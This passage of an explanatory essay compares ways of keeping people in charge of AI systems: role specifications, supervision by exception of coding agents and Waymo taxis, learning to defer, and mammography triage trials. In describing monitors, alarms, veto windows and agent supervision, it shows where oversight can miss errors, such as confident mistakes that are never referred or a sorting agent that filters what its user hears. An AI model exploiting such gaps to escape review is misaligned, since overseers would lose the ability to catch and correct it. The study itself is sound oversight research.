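- In endpoint action there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, and there may be no limit fixed in advance. The planner asks when the driver is leaving, who else is coming and what they need to bring, with each question depending on earlier answers. It may end up suggesting the train.

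Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, where the program consults the oracle once and returns the oracle's answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, where the program can consult the oracle as often as it needs. With the same oracle, a Turing reduction can solve more problems, which is one reason the paper recommends involved interaction.

The classes are useful for ruling roles out. A pharmacist who can only block a prescription can supply friction or an emergency stop, but she can't correct a dose. The classes are less useful for showing that a role is filled. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score appears to make the final choice, but a fixed rule could replace the bank's judgment, so its role is only trivial monitoring. The mathematics also doesn't account for what people can manage. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is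 computationally equivalent to one choice among about a million (2^20) options, but a person can manage only the questions.

The paper also sorts failures into five groups:

- the machine, such as biased or unexpected outputs;
- the workflow, such as too little time to react;
- the interface between person and machine, such as outputs that nobody can understand;
- the person, such as fatigue or automation bias;
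- outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or a poor safety culture.

In the 2018 Uber crash, the driver's inattention was one of several failures. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise pedestrians crossing the road away from a designated crossing, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The groups grew largely out of one co-author's consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, whose developers repeatedly dismissed problems as "human error" and therefore not their responsibility. The list is therefore a good prompt for designers, but it does not show how common each failure is.

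*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes a trade-off in how much a person is involved. A long exchange between person and system is easier to explain, because each question and answer leaves a record of what went into the result. But it is also harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake, because each answer shaped the next question. With a single approval at the end, it is clear who decided, but the machine's reasons stay hidden. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, which is probably too strong, since an investigator with a full log could often rerun the system with one answer changed, though not the person's side of the exchange. For shared blame, the paper points to British asbestos cases, where courts could not tell which employer had caused a worker's cancer and held liable every employer who had materially increased the risk.

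### Several people, watching different things

One person rarely has the information for every role. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers, and the people in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene, in a repeating cycle. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist in the real-time layer corrects the report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a safety officer watches for patterns across many patients, and a committee might restrict the tool to certain groups. In the compliance layer, an officer checks the tool against regulations and contracts, and can require its developers to retrain it. People in one layer can also pass a problem to another.

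This helps especially with bias. One of their worked examples is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager can notice that one recording is bad and judge that applicant herself, but only a technician with figures for whole groups can see that the system marks down non-native speakers in general. A compliance officer then judges whether this amounts to discrimination.

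Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a gap in oversight, because two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether overseers who use the template catch more errors.

### The fields of a role specification

American safety regulators have written down human roles in detail for decades, and Crootof and colleagues recommend their rules on railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models. Those rules and the template of Gaube and colleagues between them cover most of what a role specification needs. It has eight fields:

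- **Purpose:** which role the person fills, and which comes first if they have several.
- **Trigger:** what brings a case to them, such as every output, every refusal, an alarm or a random selection.
- **Information:** what they see, including facts that the system lacks. The railway rules are specific enough to put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view and allow no more than seven colours.
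- **Time:** how long they have for each case, and how much warning they get before they must act.
- **Authority:** whether they can stop, change or only explain an output, and what protects them if they disagree with it.
- **Training:** what they must know about the task and about the system's typical failures, and how often they practise.
- **Workload limit:** the most cases or hours they can take on, and what happens to the cases above that limit.
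- **Success measure:** the result they should achieve, how someone will check it, and what the organisation will do if they fall short. Railway companies must document their assumptions about human performance in a form that they can later compare with experience.

The fields depend on one another. If a clinic wants its pharmacist to catch wrong doses, it has to work out how long a proper check takes before setting her workload limit. If it instead bases the checking time on the number of requests, it may end up with ten-second checks.

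Organisations may also be dishonest about why they keep a person in the loop, since few companies will admit that they keep someone to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that can defend their description of the role, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse to describe it or describe it falsely.

### Can anyone do the job?

One objection is that naming a role does not make anyone able to fill it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A specification can grant the power, its information and training fields help with the knowledge, and a workload limit reduces fatigue. But it cannot make someone still care after thousands of cases, and Gaube and colleagues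 warn that productivity targets often reward people for accepting the AI's outputs quickly. A better specification also won't keep reviewers' skills from fading.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw some of this in four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists, reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, about fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear account of their role and tasks, but they also wanted to understand how the AI decided, make a real contribution, and have contact with colleagues. Because the workshops recorded what people wanted, they don't show that a clear role helps people catch more errors.

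Defenders can answer that the success measure exists for this reason. If the pharmacist keeps missing wrong doses, the clinic has to redesign her job or stop counting her as a safeguard. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may not be worth the effort, and suggest other ways to reach the same goals. Accuracy standards and audits can reduce errors, a right to contest decisions can protect dignity, and making companies pay for the harm they cause can provide accountability.

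This answer is convincing for errors and emergencies, because an organisation can count errors and rehearse emergencies. It is weaker for dignity and fairness, where Crootof and colleagues concede that it may be nearly impossible to check whether a person achieves the goal. An organisation that kept people only where it could measure their effect might keep a clerk who corrects misspelt names and remove the official who hears appeals. To avoid that, it would have to accept weaker evidence for the official, such as interviews with people whose appeals she heard, and say so in the specification.

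## The view that people should supervise and step in by exception

On this view, the system acts by default while people watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Its supporters argue that a reviewer won't have time to read everything, even if her role specification gives her authority and training. They would rather she focus on the few outputs that need her attention.

### More output than anyone can read

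Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, measured this limit among its staff, who delegate much of their work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task in many steps. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

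*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's figures for how long it would take to read a week of agent output: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The engineers therefore can't review everything, but the marketing staff could in a day and a half of work. These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking a contract takes longer than reading it. However, people don't need to read an agent's every intermediate step if they can test the result.

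Requiring approval also delays the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. An idle agent costs little, though, so the delay matters only if somebody needs the result sooner.

Supporters also argue that a supervisor can see patterns that no single case reveals, as the technician does when comparing whole groups of job applicants. This is a good reason for monitoring overall results, but an organisation could do that while still having people approve each case.

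### From robot arms to AI agents

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan described it in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), when engineers were working out how to operate a robot arm on the Moon from Earth. A signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator steering by hand had to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving the machine a goal and enough autonomy to pursue it between messages.

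Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result, so someone who only watches a screen is doing one of the five parts.

A programmer with a coding agent does much the same job. She decides what to build, writes the instructions, watches the agent edit files and run tests, interrupts if it goes wrong, and improves the instructions for next time. But she has the opposite difficulty to the Moon operator, because the agent acts faster than she can follow. It also chooses many of its own steps, so she can't list in advance everything it might do.

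### How a supervisor keeps control

A veto window is a delay before an output takes effect, during which a person can block it. The clinic's 10,000 monthly requests come to about 480 each working day. A pharmacist who spends three minutes on each can review 160 in eight hours, and the other 320 go out unread at five o'clock. A longer window would help only briefly, because another 480 arrive the next day, so she needs some way to choose which ones to read.

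An alarm can choose which decisions the pharmacist checks. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. Of the 200 wrong decisions each month it flags 180, and of the 9,800 right ones it flags 490. The pharmacist then has 670 cases to check, which takes about 34 hours instead of 500, and about one in four of them is wrong. The other 20 wrong decisions go out unchecked. A more sensitive alarm would miss fewer errors but give her more false alarms. She gets one alarm every 15 minutes, which is within a guideline that many industrial plants follow. The guideline, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, treats an average of less than one every ten minutes as manageable.

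An escalation rule specifies who must respond to an alarm, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It should also require alarms to be ranked by urgency, which Anthropic's agents did badly. One engineer complained that the agents' minor requests sounded as urgent as their more serious problems. Hochstein connects this to an older idea in automation research, that a machine can't determine when to interrupt people without some model of what they are doing.

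Limits set in advance reduce how often anyone has to respond. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The clinic could let its system read every patient's record but never change a dose. It could also add a circuit breaker that halts all decisions if refusals pass a set number in an hour. After interviewing 18 senior practitioners, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* that an agent's authority should match the safeguards around it, because too much authority is dangerous and too little creates pointless friction. They leave this for others to test.

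Supervision is safest when someone can undo the system's actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Sending an email to a customer was one example. If that figure is roughly right, a company could require approval only for the irreversible actions, about one in 125, and let the rest proceed. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work. The irreversible share may be much higher in a hospital or a law firm.

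Stopping a system and rolling it back are separate abilities. A stop button is useful only if the system has a safe state to stop in, and a rollback needs a record of the system's earlier state. A rollback can restore files and settings, but it can't undo some effects outside the system, such as a patient swallowing a pill.

The last mechanism is the ratio of supervisors to systems. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives a way to estimate it for robots. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to set it going again. One person can handle at most NT/IT + 1 robots. For example, if an agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise up to 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. This is an upper limit because the formula assumes that requests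 arrive evenly and that the person switches between them instantly.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis use most of these mechanisms. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. The cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants had less than two minutes per ride on average.

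Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a question when it meets something it can't interpret, and it can reject the answer. Waymo says it has never used its staff to drive a car remotely on public roads. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A separate US team deals with collisions and the emergency services. Tesla lets its remote staff take control and drive at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which compares seven companies.

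A Waymo assistant is in the loop for a single decision, by the causal test, if the car waits for her answer. For most of a ride she is not even on the loop, because she isn't watching and would not know to intervene. The arrangement depends on the car's software detecting when it needs help, and if the software misreads a street with high confidence, the car won't send her a question.

Asking a person for help doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Markey's office reports that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene.

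In November 2026, federal regulators were investigating whether a Waymo software fix had worked, because reports of its cars passing stopped school buses had continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). An assistant who answers questions from one car at a time would struggle to notice such a pattern, so someone also has to supervise the whole fleet.

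If the connection fails or becomes too slow, many of these cars are designed to pull over. This is usually sensible, but a stopped car can be a hazard. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, as Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*.

A company also can't use the average workload to work out how many staff it needs in a crisis. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that malfunctions during power cuts and traffic jams on 4 July have since drawn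 public scrutiny in the city.

The US has no federal standard for remote assistance. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office says he is drafting a law to restrict the use of remote operators.

### How people supervise coding agents

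The best evidence that practice is moving towards supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic published its data in February 2026, the tool by default asked users to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), up from 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience, and advises governments against requiring approval of every action.

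The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, arguing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. They still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data therefore show that users are paying some attention, but not how many mistakes they catch.

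Agents also pause to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses mean the user doesn't have to watch constantly, but like the taxis' questions, they help only when the system detects that it needs help.

Anthropic has since changed the default for most of its plans to auto mode, in which the agent works for long stretches without asking a person to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, which suggests that many approved out of habit. It also reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

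Supervising agents still takes work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions. Some staff have built an agent that sorts the requests from their other agents. This saves attention, but the sorting agent decides which problems its user hears about, and someone has to check that it decides well.

### What the view assumes

Supervision by exception works only if the supervisor can see when something goes wrong. Software suits it unusually well because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to this kind of supervision may be slower where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. Even within one system, some errors are easier to see than others. A patient whom the clinic wrongly refuses a drug rings to complain, but one who wrongly receives a renewal may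 simply keep taking it. A supervisor who relied on complaints would think the system was too strict and might loosen it, which would make the hidden errors more common.

Supervisors also need time to act. Reading the log the next day is soon enough for a drug that does harm over months, but not for a dose that could harm the patient overnight. The clinic could therefore keep requiring prior approval for the few drugs that can do serious harm within a day, and supervise the rest.

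Finally, supervisors must stay skilled enough to intervene. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about losing the skills to write and critique code. Today's supervisors mostly learned by doing the work that agents now do, and their successors may not get that chance. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, while its managers looked for people who already had good judgment. Hochstein points out that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. An organisation that relies on supervisors may have to pay some people to keep doing the work themselves, even where an agent would do it faster.

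## The view that each case should go to whichever does it better, machine or person

A supervisor can only step in if she notices that something is wrong. Deferral gives the job of noticing to the system, which estimates how likely it is to make a mistake on each case and passes on the cases that a person would probably handle better. By the causal test, the person is in the loop for the cases that reach her, because nothing happens to them until she decides. The rest are fully automated. Supporters see no reason to choose one arrangement for 10,000 cases when most are easy and a few are hard.

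### The rule for passing on a case

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should decline to name a character, which is when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of declining. Later versions allow for the person who takes over the case being wrong too. Let p be the system's chance of error on a case, q the person's chance of error on the same case, L the cost of an error, and r the cost of a review. The system should defer when

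p·L > q·L + r

The left side is the expected loss from letting the system decide, and the right side is the expected loss from asking the person. Dividing by L gives p > q + r/L, so the system's chance of error must exceed the person's by more than r/L to justify the review.

Suppose a wrong decision at the prescription clinic costs $500 on average, the pharmacist gets 1% of her reviews wrong, and each review costs $10. Then r/L is 2%, and the system should defer whenever its chance of error exceeds 3%. If the pharmacist got 3% wrong, the threshold would be 5%. The cost of an error has an even larger effect. With the pharmacist's error rate at 1%, the threshold falls to 1.2% if an error costs $5,000 and rises to 21% if it costs $50, so the clinic would want a much lower threshold for a blood thinner than for a hay fever spray.

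The clinic's gain depends on how the system's errors are spread across requests. Suppose the system has a 0.5% chance of error on 9,000 of its monthly requests and a 15.5% chance on the other 1,000. That makes 45 errors in the first group and 155 in the second, or 200 in all.

| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides everything | 200 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
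| The pharmacist decides everything | 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| The pharmacist decides the 1,000 risky requests | 55 | $27,500 | $10,000 | $37,500 |

Deferral is the cheapest option here and also produces the fewest errors, because the system is more accurate than the pharmacist on the easy requests and less accurate on the risky ones. If the system had the same 2% chance of error on every request, none would cross the 3% threshold, so none would go to her. The clinic also shouldn't refer a request just because it is hard for the system. If the pharmacist got 14% of the risky requests wrong, the threshold for them would be 16%, and the system should keep them all.

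### Calibrated confidence

To apply the rule, the system has to estimate p. It is calibrated if its estimates match the actual error rates, so that about 3 in 100 of the decisions it gives a 3% chance of error turn out wrong. The clinic can check this by grouping past decisions by estimated risk and counting the errors in each group. An overconfident system might estimate a 1% risk for cases where the true risk is 6%, and so decide cases it should refer. An underconfident system would refer too many easy requests to the pharmacist.

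With language models, a common substitute for p is self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, so their method uses expert reviews to estimate how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

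Some systems only rank cases from safest to riskiest. A clinic can use such a ranking to refer the riskiest tenth of its requests to a pharmacist, which sets the pharmacist's workload. But the clinic can't tell from the ranking whether the cut-off falls at a 3% risk of error or a 0.3% risk, so it doesn't know whether it is referring too many cases or too few.

### Learning to defer

An engineer can add Chow's rule to a finished system. "Learning to defer", which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the system and the referral rule together, so the rule accounts for the particular expert's strengths and weaknesses. Every case in the training data must include the details, the right answer and the expert's decision.

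Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) set out the standard version in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. The system is trained to minimise the number of wrong final answers, whether they come from the system itself or from an expert it deferred to. The best possible rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. This is essentially Chow's rule with the review cost r set to zero, so an organisation that pays for its reviews has to add that cost back.

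Training can't minimise this count directly, because a small adjustment to the system usually leaves the count unchanged, which doesn't show which way to adjust next. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the count with a smooth measure. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, the measure rewards the system for scoring the right answer highly and, if the expert got that case right, for scoring "defer" highly too. They proved that the measure is consistent, meaning that the rule that minimises it also minimises the original count.

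Suppose the pharmacist is excellent with kidney patients but often misses interactions with herbal remedies, and the system is mediocre at both. A rule based only on the system's confidence would send her both kinds of case. A jointly trained rule would send her the kidney patients and leave the herbal remedy cases to the system, because she would do worse on them than it would.

Most of these methods assume that the expert performs equally well all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy exams they correctly called normal, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the clinic's pharmacist went from 1% errors to 5% as she tired, the right threshold would rise from 3% to 7%, and the system should send her fewer cases. Mou and colleagues' method tracks whether her recent answers were right and adjusts the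 referrals. It outperformed standard learning to defer at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models the expert's accuracy by the number of cases she has handled, so that it rises as she warms up and then declines. Both papers tested their methods on simulated experts. Tracking recent answers may also be hard in a real clinic, which might not learn for months whether an answer was right.

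### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Breast screening is a good place to try case-by-case referral. In most European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, even though the great majority are normal and radiologists are scarce.

Most early results came from replaying old exams. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test in which software sorted out the clearly normal exams and helped radiologists with the rest. The combination found 89.8% of cancers, against 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the software alone, and had the best specificity. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million exams. Designs in which AI sorted the exams cut the number of initial readings by 44–70% and found about as many cancers as before. But only two of the 13 studies were prospective, and a replay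 can't show how radiologists behave when they see a different mix of exams.

The MASAI trial in Sweden did put radiologists in that position. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported reading worked. A commercial program, Transpara, gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists turned on the marks after reading the image themselves. If the program produced no score, the exam went to standard reading.

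The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI support and 765 without it.

A method that finds more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily miss fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's margin allowed the AI-supported rate to be up to 20% higher than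 the standard one, and the top of the interval falls just inside that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the interval also allows for an 18% increase. The trial established that AI-supported reading was no worse by the chosen margin, with a little over half the work.

This is strong evidence for using a machine to allocate human attention, but weaker evidence for letting it decide alone, because at least one radiologist read every exam. Gommers said that the study does not support replacing professionals. The radiologists also often overruled the program. They were told to recall every woman in about the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Because the program marked the images to help radiologists read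 them, as well as sorting them, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from good referral and how much from the marks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

### AITIC: exams that no radiologist needs to read

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and tested a strategy in which no radiologist read some of the exams. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. The trial included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. It was paired, so every exam went through two strategies in parallel. In one, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the other, the same version of Transpara scored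 it first. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

The AI strategy left 19,917 exams unread and cut the reading workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.3 under standard reading, but it also recalled more women for further tests, 5.5% against 4.8%. According to OncoDaily's summary of the same title, the margin for both measures was a relative difference of 5%. The AI strategy met that margin on detection, where it was superior, but not on recalls, which rose by 14.8%. The extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary mammograms, while both rates stayed about the same in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

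The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which the AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that the program had rated low-risk, and radiologists using AI had read the other 13 exams and judged them normal. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, adds that in 91% of these cases only one of the two standard readers spotted the cancer, which suggests that the signs were subtle.

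Eleven cancers in 19,917 exams is about one in 1,800. Radiologists made nearly 40,000 readings to find them, or about 3,600 for each cancer. In the exams that the program passed on, they found one cancer for every 100 readings. Someone applying Chow's rule could use the trial's results, but would still have to judge whether avoiding one missed cancer justifies 3,600 readings or whether those hours would save more lives elsewhere.

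The paired design was good for comparing the strategies because it used the same women for both. Two radiologists still read all 19,917 exams that the program's strategy would have left unread. The 11 cancers are therefore a minimum, because the trial couldn't count cancers in low-risk exams that those radiologists also missed. It also couldn't compare interval cancers between the strategies, because each woman had the benefit of both. The trial tested how well the program sorts exams, but not what happens to women when a clinic relies on that sorting and radiologists don't read the low-risk exams. ScreenPoint states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers this use.

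### Confident errors

A system never refers a case that it gets wrong with high confidence. In the clinic's example, 45 of the 55 remaining errors are in requests the pharmacist never sees. The arrangement also doesn't correct the low estimates that kept those requests from her, because the right answer becomes known only when someone reviews the case.

Saketos and colleagues show how this can become self-sustaining. If a few early reviews make the model look reliable at some level of confidence, the system stops referring cases at that level and so stops collecting the evidence that would expose the mistake. To prevent this, they start from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and keep referring cases until enough reviews have come back. This works if accuracy at each level stays constant, as they assume. To detect a later decline, the clinic would also have to send the pharmacist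 some randomly chosen confident cases, and pay for reviews that mostly find no errors.

A better model doesn't necessarily have fewer of these blind spots. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past exams. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule most of these women would have had one reader with either version. Not all of the lower scores were errors, since ecancer cites estimates that only 20–30% of interval cancers were detectable at the previous screening.

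A confident error can also mislead a person who does see the case. MASAI's radiologists could see the risk scores, and Hernström and colleagues wanted this to reduce false alarms on low-risk exams. That helps when the score is right, but if an exam showing cancer gets a score of 2, the radiologist reading it has been primed to expect no cancer.

### What reaches the person

Reviewers in this arrangement see an unusual selection of cases. In AITIC, about one in 50 exams that the AI strategy sent to radiologists contained a detected cancer, compared with one in 158 under standard reading. New radiologists learn what a normal breast looks like by reading thousands of normal exams, so they lose much of that practice when a program removes most of those exams. Experienced reviewers may also lose skill, and they no longer get the easy cases that gave them a rest.

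This selection can also make the clinic's figure for q wrong. If the clinic measured the pharmacist's 1% error rate on ordinary requests, she will probably make more errors when she sees only the difficult ones, and more still at the end of a day of them. The clinic needs to measure her error rate on the cases it refers to her.

Many referred cases will still be false alarms. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied a different program in Aberdeen. Reviewers took another look at 1,345 exams that two readers had passed but the program had flagged. They dismissed 1,290 of the flags, most within 30 seconds. The other 55 women had further tests, which found 11 cancers. Catching those cancers was well worth the effort, but reviewers had to take each flag seriously while dismissing about 24 in every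 25.

### Too many referrals at once

The pharmacist needs about 50 hours a month to handle the clinic's 1,000 referrals at three minutes each. But uncertain cases often arrive together, because whatever makes one case unusual tends to affect others. If a common drug ran short and doctors switched patients to substitutes, the system might refer 4,000 requests in a month, and the pharmacist would need 200 hours.

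Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's backlog in the San Francisco power cut arose this way, on a day when its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Saketos and colleagues would adjust the threshold to the length of the queue. Each referral delays the ones behind it, so each review costs more as the backlog grows. If waiting raised the clinic's cost from $10 to $60 a case, the threshold would rise from 3% to 13%. This is the cheapest response once a queue has formed, but the system then keeps more doubtful cases on the days when it has the most of them. For a drug that can kill, the clinic would do better to let the patient wait or to have a second pharmacist on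 call.

Staffing also has to cover cases that the system never scores. In Aberdeen, an old coding error kept the images of 29% of the women from reaching the system, and about a tenth of the exams that did reach it were outside its intended use. No one was harmed, because every woman still got the usual two readers. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the expected referrals would have had too few readers.

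### Thresholds go stale

A threshold fits the system, people and cases measured when it was set. The Aberdeen program's vendor advised recalibrating it before the study began. Time constraints and governance rules prevented this, so the team used thresholds from older data at the same site. They also paused all changes to the imaging machines, because earlier work there suggested that such changes could affect the program. The program still flagged 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in the older data. De Vries and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increase was due to chance or to a software update to the machines before the study.

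Updating the AI can also change the effect of a threshold. The newer version of Transpara gives its top score of 10 to more cancers, so the same rule of sending every 10 to two radiologists sends them more cancers after the update. A hospital can postpone an update during a trial, but not for the whole life of a screening programme, so it will have to recheck its thresholds whenever the software, the machines or the patients change.

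## The view that a system may run unchecked once its output meets a set standard

Deferral sends doubtful cases to a person and leaves the rest unchecked, so someone has to decide how good the system must be on the unchecked cases. Supporters of this view would let a system run unchecked, on all its cases or a defined class of them, once the organisation has written down how good the output must be and shown that the system meets that standard. They see human review as one way of getting good output, worth keeping only where it works better than the alternatives.

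### The case against checking everything

People make mistakes too, and *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) notes that an organisation that doesn't audit its human decisions may be "in the dark" about their quality. When someone does measure that quality, it can be poor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites three studies of how well ophthalmologists detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage from diabetes and can lead to blindness. By examining patients' eyes directly, the ophthalmologists found, on average, 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a stricter photographic method identified.

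Review also takes time and can introduce errors. Suppose the prescription clinic's pharmacist spends 500 hours a month reviewing all 10,000 decisions, corrects half of the 200 wrong ones, and changes 1% of the 9,800 right ones to wrong ones. She removes 100 errors and adds 98. If a better system made only 50 errors a month, she would remove 25 and add about 100 at the same rates, so the clinic would have fewer errors without her review.

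Sometimes the alternative to an unchecked AI system is no service at all. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. The system that Abràmoff and colleagues tested runs in an ordinary doctor's office, and staff with no experience of eye photography learned to operate it in four hours. If a specialist had to confirm every result, many of the patients the system could reach would have to wait.

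Supporters add that outsiders can check whether a system meets a measured standard, but can learn from a reviewer's signature only that somebody signed. If the clinic publishes a limit of 2% wrong decisions, a patients' group can ask to see the audit.

### Barring people from intervening

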